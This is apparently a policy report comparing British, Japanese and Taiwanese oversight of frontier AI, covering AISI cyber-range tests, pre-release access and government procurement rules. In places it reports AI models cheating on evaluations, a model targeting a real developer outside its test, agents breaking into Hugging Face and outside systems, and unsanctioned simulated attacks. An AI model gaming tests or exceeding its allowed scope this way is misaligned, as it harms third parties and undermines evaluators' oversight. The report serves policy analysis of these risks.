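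| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones tests whether a model can complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and that it completed an average of 22 steps over its ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The average shows partial progress that a count of complete successes would miss. For example, a model that always stopped at step 31 would have no complete successes despite being nearly able to do the whole attack.

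*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the number of successes on The Last Ones and became the first model to solve the second range, Cooling Tower. Ten attempts is a small sample, so even if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better on The Last Ones in almost a fifth of such comparisons. Being the first to solve Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of improvement.

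AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity authority. It announced on December 1, 2026 that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a way in, so the models had to find routes the testers had not intended, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An infrastructure fault unrelated to the test stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

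Several conditions limit the finding:

- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the result does not apply to the versions that the public can use.
- No security team was watching the network or trying to stop the attack.
- A setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.
- All three models came from one developer, so the test doesn't show how OpenAI's competitors would do.

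The head start is the most problematic of these, because it concerns the part of an attack that a well-run company tries hardest to prevent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same range. If it had the same head start, the error alone can't explain the Astra models' success. Twelve successes in a row are also hard to attribute to luck, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would manage that only about 5% of the time.

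The attack's low cost may matter as much as its success. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, while the median run cost $168, by AISI's estimate. Twelve runs at the median price would cost around $2,000, a trivial amount even for Taiwan's evaluation budget. The main expense is the experts who build the network and interpret the results, and the main difficulty is getting a model with its safeguards off.

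AISI's own research gives two more reasons to treat the numbers with care. It found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, with models sometimes looking for a shortcut to the answer instead of doing the task, according to a July 2026 entry in its updates. Testers who miss this may overestimate a model's abilities. AISI also found that models do better when allowed more computing, so a test with a low limit can underestimate them.

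AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A government testing for hacking ability therefore cannot limit its tests to products that companies sell for security work.

### British work on biology and loss of control

AISI also studies the other severe risks, though its published results there are less dramatic. In October 2026 it reported on making biological models safer by leaving dangerous material out of their training data. This worked for protein models with downloadable weights and did little damage to their other abilities, but further training could undo it. The finding matters to governments because no one can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

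On loss of control, AISI has studied whether AI agents can copy themselves, break out of a closed test environment or sabotage research on AI safety. In November 2025 it published alignment evaluations of three Claude models, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend. One was an early version of Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had supplied before release. In September 2026 it found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models.

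This work can itself be dangerous. ITmedia NEWS's *「Claude Mythos 5」、危害の兆候を顧みず実在の開発者を標的に* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software developer outside the test during one of AISI's routine cyber evaluations in 2026. AISI then tightened the security of its test environment. Any government that starts testing for dangerous capabilities needs to budget for secure facilities as well as testers, and a small institute that tried to save money on the facilities could do real harm.

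### How Britain gets models before their release

AISI has voluntary arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Developers benefit because government testers have expertise in areas such as biological weapons and can find faults before criminals do. Developers can also tell customers and politicians that an independent body has examined their models.

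Governments can help each other get access to models. In April 2024 the UK and the United States agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. Their safety institutes then evaluated an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment, and published the results at the end of that year.

The type of access testers get matters as much as the date they get it. Customers can use a model once it is on sale, but its safeguards will block many of the requests a tester needs to make. Measuring the model's full ability requires a version without safeguards, which only the developer can supply. AISI has also tested the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models. No outsider could reach those monitors without the companies' help.

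Part of this arrangement broke down in September 2026. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. An American official said that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

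The White House also wanted time to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This argument is serious because a model that can find unknown flaws in software endangers anyone who has not fixed them, and each additional organization with access could leak it. But Britain uses much of the same software and would have had less time to prepare.

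The companies did not object. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), also citing Politico, reported that Anthropic limited AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1 after the request. The request seems to have been enough, without any law or formal order. But AISI continued some of its work, and on September 28 it published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks.

The dispute was short. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, allowing American developers to give Britain early access to their models again. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in a speech that month that the government had worked with Washington to keep the access. He added that AISI could use Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most powerful model, which the company had withheld from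 release because of safety concerns, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*.

Britain may have recovered its access partly because AISI tests models well. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that most people he knew would name the UK as the leading country for this kind of testing. If American officials and companies find British tests useful, they have a reason to let them continue. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have less to offer in a similar dispute, because their institutes have not shown that they can find things the developers would miss.

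Having a minister who could raise the matter with another government also helped. AISI is part of Narayan's department, so the two were closely linked. But a prime minister's office or a foreign ministry could have made the same case, and AISI would still have needed the same goodwill. The episode is better evidence for the value of skilled testers than for the value of any particular type of ministry.

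A British law requiring pre-release access would not have removed the problem entirely, because a company facing opposite demands from London and Washington might sell its model in the UK later or not at all. But the law could forbid companies to sell untested models in the UK, which would give Britain a bargaining position that doesn't depend on their goodwill.

### Models that need no permission

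Governments can avoid the access problem by testing models with downloadable weights. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. Another AISI study that month found that recent open models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months.

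The most realistic way for Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to start is probably to test an open model with its safeguards removed. They could do this on their own computers without anyone's permission. Criminals can download the same model, so the results would show what attackers with modest resources can do now.

However, a government that tests only open models could be most of a generation behind when a new closed model appears, because closed models have improved quickly. In eight months, AISI's results on them went from 3 successes in 10 on a weak network to 12 in 12 on a much stronger one. AISI also cautioned that the gap it measured does not show whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

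### Has a test ever delayed or changed a release?

No developer appears to have publicly delayed a release because of a result from any of the four institutes. The evidence that testing changed a product is strongest for the UK's AISI. During 2025 it sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI said some led to fixes. Anthropic said it had restructured part of its safeguards after British and American government testers found a way around them.

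These effects are real and meet the test of a developer fixing a model after an official finding. They concern the safeguards around a model, which a company can often improve in days without losing sales, while holding back a whole model is far more expensive.

Developers seem to have initiated the largest decisions of 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 without a general release, and AISI's assessment came out shortly afterwards, as Digital Today reported. AISI may have shared its results with Anthropic earlier, but the public record doesn't show that they caused the decision. Google also withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public over safety concerns, with no sign that AISI prompted this.

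OpenAI's first Astra model, while still in development, did well enough in the company's preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI responded by further testing its safeguards and security controls. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, it later credited internal and external testing with making the model harder to misuse (OpenAI). AISI's December result supported the "Critical" rating that OpenAI had already given both Astra models.

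Independent confirmation is still useful because developers have an interest in how the public sees their models. OpenAI's rating is more believable because a government team reached a similar conclusion with its own test. Other parts of government can also act on such findings. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC warned that organizations must reassess their resilience now.

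That warning may be the most practical use of AISI's work so far. The institute cannot keep a dangerous model off the market, but it can help hospitals, banks and power companies prepare if its results reach them early enough. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra was already public when the warning appeared, so those organizations had to rely on OpenAI's safeguards while they improved their own defenses.

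## Rules for other public bodies and the government's own use of AI

A government that cannot keep a model off the market can still decide whether and on what terms its own offices use it. Most of what Japan's Digital Agency has done about AI risk concerns the government's own use of AI. It helped write the rules that national ministries follow when they buy generative AI, and it runs an AI service that about 100,000 officials could use by the end of May 2026. Taiwan's MODA instead wrote a framework that other regulators must use to assess AI in their own industries.

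Both sets of rules cover uses of AI. They can catch a tax chatbot that gives wrong answers, but they offer little protection against a model that can break into networks, because it can do so whether or not a ministry buys it. Neither set of rules is publicly known to have stopped a project, although the Japanese procedure has shaped at least one.

### Japan's guideline on buying and using generative AI

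Japan's Digital Agency drew up the first version of its generative AI guideline with the economy and internal affairs ministries, and a government board approved it on May 27, 2025, according to *The Guideline for Japanese Governments’ Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI*. It covered only systems that produce text. The board approved Version 2.0 on June 12, 2026, and it took effect on September 1, adding systems that take in speech or produce images and speech. AI agents and video tools have no detailed rules yet, but ministries must report on them and on any serious incidents they cause.

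The guideline binds officials. According to the Digital Agency's official text, suppliers have to meet only the requirements that a ministry writes into the tender or contract. The guideline also excludes systems that handle state secrets or sensitive information about national security and public order. Ministries have good reasons to keep these systems away from a panel of outside experts, but they are also the systems where an AI failure could do the most damage.

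Each Japanese ministry must have a chief AI officer, a senior official who promotes the use of AI and manages its risks. All of them have appointed one, according to the *Guideline for Japanese Government’s Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. For each project, the officer and the planners use a three-question form to help them judge whether it is likely to be high-risk.

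| Question | Answer that lowers the risk | Answer that raises it |
|---|---|---|
| What is the work? | A mistake would do no serious harm | A mistake could seriously affect people's rights, safety or property, or a company's business |
| Who uses the system? | Officials, or outsiders who know enough to judge its output | The general public |
| Does a person check the output? | Someone judges it before use | Nobody does |

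A system whose mistakes could shut down a company may be high-risk based on the first answer alone. A program that answers emails without anyone reading the replies is high-risk even if a single ministry uses it for harmless correspondence. The guideline rates a search tool that helps registered users find public services as low-risk.

The first version also asked whether a system learned from confidential or personal data. The Digital Agency dropped this question from the test because the government's cybersecurity standards already cover access to data. One of its advisers worried that the change would alarm the public, according to the agency's minutes of a January meeting, *第2回 先進的AI利活用アドバイザリーボード* (2026).

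These advisers sit on the Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board. The Digital Agency is the board's secretariat, and J-AISI also takes part. Chief AI officers send the board a list of their ministries' AI systems about once a quarter and report any project that is probably high-risk. The board assesses the project and gives advice, but the chief AI officer makes the final decision on the risk level. The guideline doesn't require the board's approval for a project to go ahead.

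### An imaginary project, step by step

Suppose the transport ministry wants an AI system that reads bus companies' safety records and recommends which companies should lose their licenses. Under version 2.0, the project would go through these steps:

1. The planners set out what the system is for, what could go wrong and how they will prevent it. They can ask the Digital Agency's AI consultation desk for help.
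2. The chief AI officer goes through the three questions with them. A mistake could close a bus company, so the project is probably high-risk even though an official will check each recommendation.
3. The chief AI officer reports the project and its safeguards to the advisory board, and settles the risk level after hearing the board's advice.
4. The planners put the relevant items from two checklists into the tender and the contract. They must obtain basic information about the model and its performance, and they try to find out about its training data as far as is reasonable.
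5. Before the launch, they run test cases to check that the system is stable, does what the contract promised and shows no improper bias. The guideline suggests red teaming as one method.
6. After the launch, the officials who run the system check samples of its output. If the supplier brings in a major new version of the model, they check quality, bias, security and cost again before anyone uses it.
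7. If the system invents a safety violation and a company suffers for it, the ministry deals with the case and reports it to the board, which collects such cases so that other ministries can avoid them.

Ministries can shorten the procedure for a small trial and add steps for a risky use. This approach is a careful way to prevent wrong decisions about bus companies.

The ministry could also use its check on new versions to notice when a model had become much more capable, but its test cases would all be about buses. If a new version gave better recommendations and could also take over a power company's network, the officials would probably approve it. Their security check wouldn't reveal that ability, because it covers attacks on the ministry's own system.

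### What the procedure has changed

The National Tax Agency has taken a real project to members of the board. Its telephone centers answer 5.81 million calls a year, and it already has a chatbot that picks replies from a list of prepared texts. It wants to replace this with generative AI that summarizes the relevant parts of its website and links to them. On November 21, 2025, three board members discussed the plan with tax officials, according to a report from the Digital Agency. Their advice included:

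- having the chatbot restate a vague question and ask the user to confirm it
- passing users on to a person where clearly wrong answers are likely
- blocking bots, since an attacker could run up a large bill by flooding the service with questions
- stressing in the disclaimer that the answers are only general information

The report also notes a problem specific to tax. The law changes every year, so an answer based on the latest rules can be wrong for someone asking about an earlier return.

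This is the best available evidence that the Japanese rules affect real projects. The advice was practical and came early enough to be easy to follow, since the tax agency does not expect to introduce the chatbot until 2028. Nobody can yet check how much of the advice will end up in the finished service.

Evidence that a chief AI officer has stopped a project as unsafe is harder to find. According to the Digital Agency's quarterly summary, at the end of December 2025 ministries reported 319 generative AI systems in use or planned and no serious incidents. They had also discontinued 42 systems. The summary gives no reasons, so a chief AI officer may have stopped some of them as unsafe. But 34 were simple tools into which officials typed an instruction or loaded a file, and ministries probably dropped most of these because few people used them or better tools had become available.

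The agency did not publish the summary's page on high-risk projects. Its staff told the board in March 2026 that such projects were still few, according to the Digital Agency's *第3回 先進的AI利活用アドバイザリーボード* (2026). One member feared that chief AI officers would judge similar projects differently if each decided alone what counts as a serious effect. The staff replied that the consultation desk helps keep the differences small.

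A low number could mean that ministries are choosing safe projects or rating risky ones too leniently. Only the unpublished page could help an outsider tell which. The rules may also discourage officials from proposing dangerous projects, a success that would not appear in the reports.

### Gennai, the government's AI service

The Digital Agency built Gennai in-house and began testing it with its own staff in May 2025. Nineteen ministries and agencies joined the trial from January 2026. According to slides from the Digital Agency, about 100,000 officials had access by May 29, and another 80,000 in the defense, health, economy and other ministries were to follow from June. The large-scale trial runs until March 2027, after which the ministries are to pay for Gennai from their own budgets.

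These figures count people who can use Gennai, and the number who do may be much lower. As of August 2025, about half of the Digital Agency's own staff had never typed anything into it. The agency responded by putting more effort into training beginners.

Gennai offers officials a chat tool and a few dozen specialized programs, which they can use to search past government answers in parliament, research the law or correct the wording of a document. On October 20, 2026, the Digital Agency introduced tools for AI agents, along with a set of standards on governance, security and safety. The agency says it launched a prototype that drafts answers to parliamentary questions on October 30.

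The guideline already had a rule for agents that officials build themselves. If an agent would act without anyone checking its output, the ministry must prohibit it or require officials to report it before using it. Staff told the board in March that they had in mind agents that connect to other programs and may, for instance, reply to emails before a person has seen them. The rule could change what officials build, but there is no published count of agents reported or given up.

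In May 2026 the chat tool offered officials Amazon's Nova Lite and three versions of Anthropic's Claude. It offered no OpenAI models, although the agency had announced a collaboration with OpenAI on October 2, 2025. The announced subject was implementing AI in government, which is different from AISI's early access to unreleased models, so the collaboration shouldn't count as oversight.

The agency also wants to rely less on foreign AI. In May 2026 it signed contracts to test models from five Japanese companies: NTT Data, SoftBank, NEC, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks. It hopes that steady government orders will help such companies improve.

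### Can a large customer be a good overseer?

An agency that depends on AI products has reasons not to look closely for faults in them. In December 2025, Prime Minister Takaichi ordered that more than 100,000 officials have access to Gennai by May 2026. Digital Minister Matsumoto told the advisory board in March that the goal was to make Japan the easiest country in which to use AI, though with a proper balance. If the agency found a serious danger in the models behind Gennai, it would have to interrupt the work of thousands of officials and admit that its main AI project had a problem.

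Suppliers can also influence a customer that wants their products. At the January meeting, a board member argued against making suppliers disclose their models and training data, saying this would burden companies and keep start-ups from bidding. In March another member asked the agency to keep its demands on training data, model design and security realistic. Version 2.0 requires officials to seek information about training data, but only within reasonable limits. The staff had defended that limit as a way to protect trade secrets.

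The agency did not accept every request. Companies belonging to Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, had asked for lighter checks on suppliers that already hold international certificates, but agency staff told the board that they would not use outside certificates in this way for the time being.

The main reply to the worry is that officials cannot regulate AI well if they have never used it. The Digital Agency says that officials who understand AI will be better at guiding its use in the industries they oversee. This is persuasive for ordinary products. The engineers who built Gennai have also dealt with access rights, activity logs and changes of model, experience that would be useful to anyone who tests AI agents. But although an official who uses a chatbot to improve a memo learns that it sometimes makes things up, this doesn't show whether the model could help somebody attack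 a hospital.

As a large customer, a government can also set conditions on the AI services it uses. Japan's guideline does this for data security. Officials who want to use a service such as the one offered by the Chinese company DeepSeek must consider that a foreign government could censor or seize data on servers in its territory, and must seek advice from Japan's national cybersecurity office. Japan could set conditions on safety testing in the same way.

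A frontier developer would probably not change much to keep the Japanese government's business. The Digital Agency's supplementary budget for government AI is 4.4 billion yen, or about 24,000 yen for each of the 180,000 officials. The contractors include KDDI for user support, NTT Data for the platform and Toppan for data, and none of these is a frontier developer. The agency has more influence over the five Japanese companies that hope for government orders, but their models are not at the frontier.

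South Korean law requires public bodies to give priority to high-impact AI products whose effect on people's basic rights has been assessed, according to the government's 2026 guideline on such assessments. The law only tells companies to make an effort to carry out these assessments, so the prospect of government sales gives them a stronger reason to do so. A state could use the same method for frontier risk by preferring developers that let a safety institute test their models before release.

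Japan has also kept the job of judging whether frontier models are safe fairly separate from the Digital Agency, which makes the agency's enthusiasm for AI a less serious conflict of interest. On the day Prime Minister Takaichi gave the order about Gennai, she also called for J-AISI to grow to 200 people, on the scale of its British counterpart. That job went to two ministers, Onoda and Akazawa, neither of whom was the digital minister.

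### MODA's risk framework

MODA's AI Risk Classification Framework, published on July 7, 2026, is a manual for regulators. Tseng and Cheng, in *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework*, a newsletter article for the law firm Lee and Li, describe its four steps:

1. **Inventory.** The regulator lists how its industry uses AI now and plans to use it.
2. **Identification.** It compares each use with a table of 20 risk types in three categories: flaws in the design of the AI system, problems in how people operate and interact with it, and wider effects on society and the environment.
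3. **Assessment.** It judges how much harm the use could do. A use is high-risk if it could seriously harm national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment.
4. **Response.** It checks whether existing rules are good enough and plans proportionate measures to fill any gaps.

For example, a power company might let an AI system balance supply and demand. The energy regulator would list this use, note that the system could misjudge demand, and probably rate the use high-risk because a blackout might follow. The regulator might then find that the law already requires engineers to be able to override the system, or it might write a new rule.

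Regulators must carry out the assessment as if there were no existing laws or safeguards, and they don't need to wait for actual damage. This is sensible because a danger can look small only because everyone assumes the safeguard works. AISI follows the same principle when it tests models with their safeguards off, but a Taiwanese regulator with no such test has to estimate the harm.

The framework does not bind private companies directly. Tseng explains in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework* that it will affect them through what regulators do next, which could be issuing guidelines for self-discipline, screening products before companies deploy them, requiring licenses or proposing new laws. The framework also excludes military uses, so it would not apply if Taiwan's armed forces bought a frontier model to defend their networks.

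Tseng and Cheng do not list the 20 risk types, so it is unclear from their account whether dangerous capabilities or loss of control are among them. Either could fit the three categories. For example, an agent that ignores its operators' instructions could count as a design flaw, and a model that helps somebody make a weapon has an effect on society.

Even a perfect inventory would have limits. The energy regulator looks at the AI systems that power companies use, so its list is unlikely to include a frontier model that a criminal outside the industry uses to attack a power company.

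MODA is better placed to close the gap because it regulates the software industry. It could list the supply of general-purpose models as a use of AI in that industry. A model able to take over a well-defended network would then almost certainly be rated high-risk, since the potential for harm is enough, whatever the developer's safeguards. That rating would give MODA grounds to propose new powers. There is no sign so far that it has done this.

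No regulator is known to have stopped or changed a project because of the framework. This is weak evidence against the framework, because it is only five months old and ministries have until January 2028 to write their own rules. Whether it affects companies depends on those ministries, which MODA can advise but not command.

### What MODA's impact assessments ranked as urgent

When Taiwan's legislature passed the AI law, it also adopted a resolution requiring assessments of how AI affects children, human rights and gender equality. MODA published the three reports in July 2026. In each, experts ranked deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos, often of real people) among the top three risks and recommended that the government prioritize addressing them, the Central News Agency reported.

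The ranking makes sense for these subjects. Someone can make a sexual deepfake of a classmate with a cheap program, and the victim suffers at once. The ranking also fits MODA's work against scam advertisements. But deepfakes do not require a frontier model, and measures against them would do little about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The legislators chose the three subjects, so the reports are not good evidence that MODA considers those dangers unimportant. An assessment of AI's effect on national security might have produced a very different list, but the legislature did not ask for one in this resolution. MODA's published work on AI risk has followed the subjects it was given.

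### Dangers that exist before anyone uses a model

Rules on how government offices use AI can help limit the risk of losing control of it there. Japan's guideline requires ministries to limit who can access which data, keep logs, and identify agents that act without a human check. At the March meeting, a board member described J-AISI's guidance on AI incidents, which stresses being able to see what a system is doing and isolate it when something goes wrong. An agent with few permissions can do little damage even if it behaves badly and nobody has tested its model for dangerous capabilities. These precautions will matter more as officials hand more of their work to agents.

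These rules do nothing about attackers outside the government. Some dangers also arise before a model is deployed. Thieves could steal a model's weights while the developer is still training it, and an agent can cause harm during a test, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it targeted a real software developer during an AISI evaluation. The Japanese procedure begins when an official has an idea for a project, and the Taiwanese one when a regulator lists what its industry does or plans to do with AI. Neither gives the government a reason to examine a model that is still being developed.

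Japan could easily extend its rules slightly in this direction. The main text of the guideline instructs officials to obtain figures on a model's performance but does not mention the results of dangerous-capability evaluations. Ministries could ask suppliers for these results and for the name of any safety institute that tested the model before release. J-AISI could read the answers, since it already takes part in the board's work. A developer that refused to answer would risk losing the contract. The government would learn more about the models its officials use every day, though usually only after they had gone on sale.

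## How the ministries responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that could find flaws in software used around the world, and procurement rules did not protect governments from this risk. Japan had a cyber defense package within six weeks and access to the model two weeks later. Its cybersecurity office and finance minister did most of the work, and the Digital Agency supported them. In Taiwan, MODA mostly continued its existing programs. When AI agents broke into real systems that summer, none of the five main governments could count on the developer to notify them.

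### A restricted model, then a summer of break-ins

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of concern that attackers could use it, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. The first users, American companies and groups, could search their own software for vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker in, and fix them. Other governments wanted the same head start because attackers would probably have a similar model soon.

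The summer's incidents differed in that no criminal was involved. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported that about 700 agents joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Meta and Google confirmed similar cases.

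The White House invited Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to a closed meeting on August 4 about voluntary security tests of advanced models, the Central News Agency reported. The US government could call in the companies because they are American, while the Japanese and Taiwanese governments had to find other ways to reach them.

### Japan's response in the spring

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Step |
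|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Finance minister | Heard from the US Treasury that Japan would get access to Mythos |
| By May 13 | Prime minister | Ordered urgent cybersecurity measures across government |
| May 18 | Cybersecurity office and other agencies | Adopted a defense package, Project YATA-Shield |
| May 22 | Financial Services Agency | Urged top managers of financial institutions to act |
| June 2 | Finance minister | Announced that Japan had access to Mythos |
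| June 3 | Digital minister | Said the access would serve YATA-Shield |
| July 14 | Cabinet | Adopted a revised AI Basic Plan |

The government expected Matsumoto Hisashi, then digital minister, to lead work on the package, according to Bernama's *Japan to urgently develop cybersecurity measures* (2026). But Matsumoto was also cybersecurity minister, and he spoke in that role at the May 18 meeting, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The Digital Agency, the police, the financial regulator, the Defense Ministry and the Cabinet Secretariat's National Cybersecurity Office all sent senior officials.

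The cybersecurity office prepared the package. It had started work right after the April announcement and stayed in touch with the US government and Anthropic, according to a Japanese news report that the aggregator PulseAugur quotes. That is a weak source, but an early start would explain how the government could adopt the package less than a week after the prime minister's order became public.

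YATA stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI" and is also the name of a sacred mirror. Slides from Japan's health ministry, 厚生労働省's *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, summarize what the package asks of three groups:

- **Infrastructure operators** should treat security as a necessary investment, with their top managers in charge, and install software fixes quickly.
- **Government bodies** should do the same, and the cybersecurity office will audit them.
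- **Software companies** should use capable AI to find flaws before they release a product, and get fixes to customers early.

This was sensible advice, because a model that finds flaws faster leaves defenders less time to fix them. A hospital that used to install updates once a month may have to do it within days. The package covers operators in 15 sectors, and finance was to go first so that other sectors could copy what worked. But the package consists mostly of requests, and it gave officials no new power over the companies that build the models.

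On May 22, the Financial Services Agency told financial institutions to treat models such as Mythos as a matter for the whole company. It also told them to be ready to shut systems down themselves if even thorough protection could not stop an attack, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (2026). A bank is more likely to do this if the regulator that would otherwise question the shutdown has already approved of the idea.

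Japan has since replaced Matsumoto with Furukawa Toshiharu, who has the same two jobs. Furukawa was speaking as digital minister by October (林, 2026, *相次ぐ不正アクセス受け、古川デジタル相がコメント 国民に3つのサイバー対策呼び掛け*) and as cybersecurity minister in November (日本時事新聞). The double role is useful because a minister who hears a warning from the cybersecurity office can have the Digital Agency fix the government's own systems. But the arrangement depends on whom the prime minister appoints, and a prime minister could just as well pair cybersecurity with the interior or defense portfolio.

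### Access through the finance minister

Japan got access to Claude Mythos Preview through its finance minister, Katayama Satsuki, who also oversees the Financial Services Agency. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Katayama at a meeting on May 12 that access would come in about two weeks. Three weeks later, on June 2, Katayama announced that the Japanese government and some financial institutions could use the model, according to the Financial Services Agency (2026). They were among about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries that Anthropic gave access that day.

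Katayama had also been dealing with a second developer, OpenAI. At a press conference on May 29, reporters asked how the knowledge gained from newly granted access to one of its models would reach power companies and hospitals, according to a Financial Services Agency (2026) transcript. The question was fair, since a finance minister's contacts are mainly with banks.

Matsumoto, the digital minister, announced the Mythos access a day after Katayama did and said it would become part of YATA-Shield, according to PulseAugur's *Japan's government gains access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI*. Two days later he warned that Japan could become an "AI colony" if it fell behind in development. He was defending a bill that would let developers train models on medical and criminal records without people's consent, according to AsiaOne's *Japan could end up an 'AI colony' if it falls behind* (2026).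 The two messages are compatible, but Matsumoto had to promote AI and defend the country against it in the same week.

Japan was using Mythos for defense. Officials could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. This is useful, but it doesn't replace the tests that the UK's AISI runs.

Japan's access also depended on the US government. On June 12, three days after Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research's *米国政府はなぜ最先端AIを停止させたのか* (2026). Japan had an older model, but reporters asked Katayama what the suspension meant for the country, and one cited the minister's earlier post that the understanding between the two finance ministries had not changed, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki*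 (2026).

By November the ruling party was confident about these ties. Toyo Keizai (2026) headlined its interview with Taira Masaaki, a former digital minister who heads the party's cybersecurity headquarters, with the claim that the government could now work closely with American frontier AI companies if something happened. The events of May and June partly support this, but they involved a model that Anthropic and the US Treasury wanted Japan to have. An incident in which the developer was at fault would be a harder test of these ties.

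### What the revised AI Basic Plan changed

Japan's government released a draft revision of its AI Basic Plan on June 19, according to Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats*. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* reported that the cabinet adopted the final version 25 days later. National plans usually last for years, so such an early revision was unusual.

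The final text, the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), lists autonomous cyberattacks among the risks to national security. It also identifies the responsible ministries and the lead ministry for each measure, so it is good evidence of the Digital Agency's role.

| Measure | Lead | Digital Agency's place |
|---|---|---|
| YATA-Shield and checks of critical government systems with frontier AI | Cabinet Secretariat | One of 11 other bodies |
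| Stronger J-AISI | Cabinet Office | Not named |
| Review of the AI law | Cabinet Office | Not named |
| Response to AI-assisted crime and terrorism | National Police Agency | Not named |
| The government's own AI service, Gennai | Digital Agency | Lead |

Several of these entries end with "relevant ministries and agencies", so the Digital Agency may take part without being named. But the alarm about frontier AI did not prompt the cabinet to give the agency a bigger role in oversight. The agency leads on helping officials use AI, as it did before Mythos.

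The plan expands J-AISI's role to include evaluating "highly capable frontier AI" to help deter threats to national security, and assessing models' cyberattack and defense abilities. J-AISI is also to collect information on incidents and share it in a crisis. The government will build a mechanism for turning J-AISI's results into changes in ministries' rules. This mechanism matters most, because the evaluations may have no effect if nobody has to act on them.

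The plan promises more technical staff for J-AISI without setting a number or deadline. It also directs the Cabinet Office to keep reviewing the AI law as frontier models raise new risks. The final text leaves open whether a review will give officials the power to demand information from developers or find that cooperation is enough.

### MODA's minutes from June and July

MODA's senior officials meet every month, and the ministry publishes a version of the minutes that leaves out discussion items. For July 16 this is 數位發展部's *第26次主管會議紀錄* (2026). The appendix lists the month's important work under about 35 headings, seven of which mention AI:

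- the AI risk framework, which went to other regulators on July 7
- private bids to build an AI computing center
- a staffing review that looks at how 32 government bodies use AI
- an international hackathon on digital inclusion in the AI era
- legal help with coordination under the AI Basic Act
- a hunt for bugs in products the government uses
- a memorandum with Microsoft that includes AI exercises

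The risk framework, the bug hunt and the Microsoft memorandum are somewhat relevant to what a frontier model could do to Taiwan. The rest of the appendix covers subjects such as broken undersea cables, radio frequencies and open data. None of the appendix's headings mentions Mythos, a test of a frontier model or an arrangement for access with a frontier developer.

The public version isn't enough to conclude that MODA ignored Mythos, because it omits the minister's remarks and officials would hardly publish a list of weaknesses that a model had found. The cable repairs are serious security work for an island that could lose its connection to the world. The meeting also took place before most of the agent break-ins became public, so it can't show how MODA reacted to them. But two months earlier, Japan's government had published a package that named Mythos as a reason for it. If advanced AI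 had changed MODA's priorities by July, at least one of the 35 headings should have reflected that.

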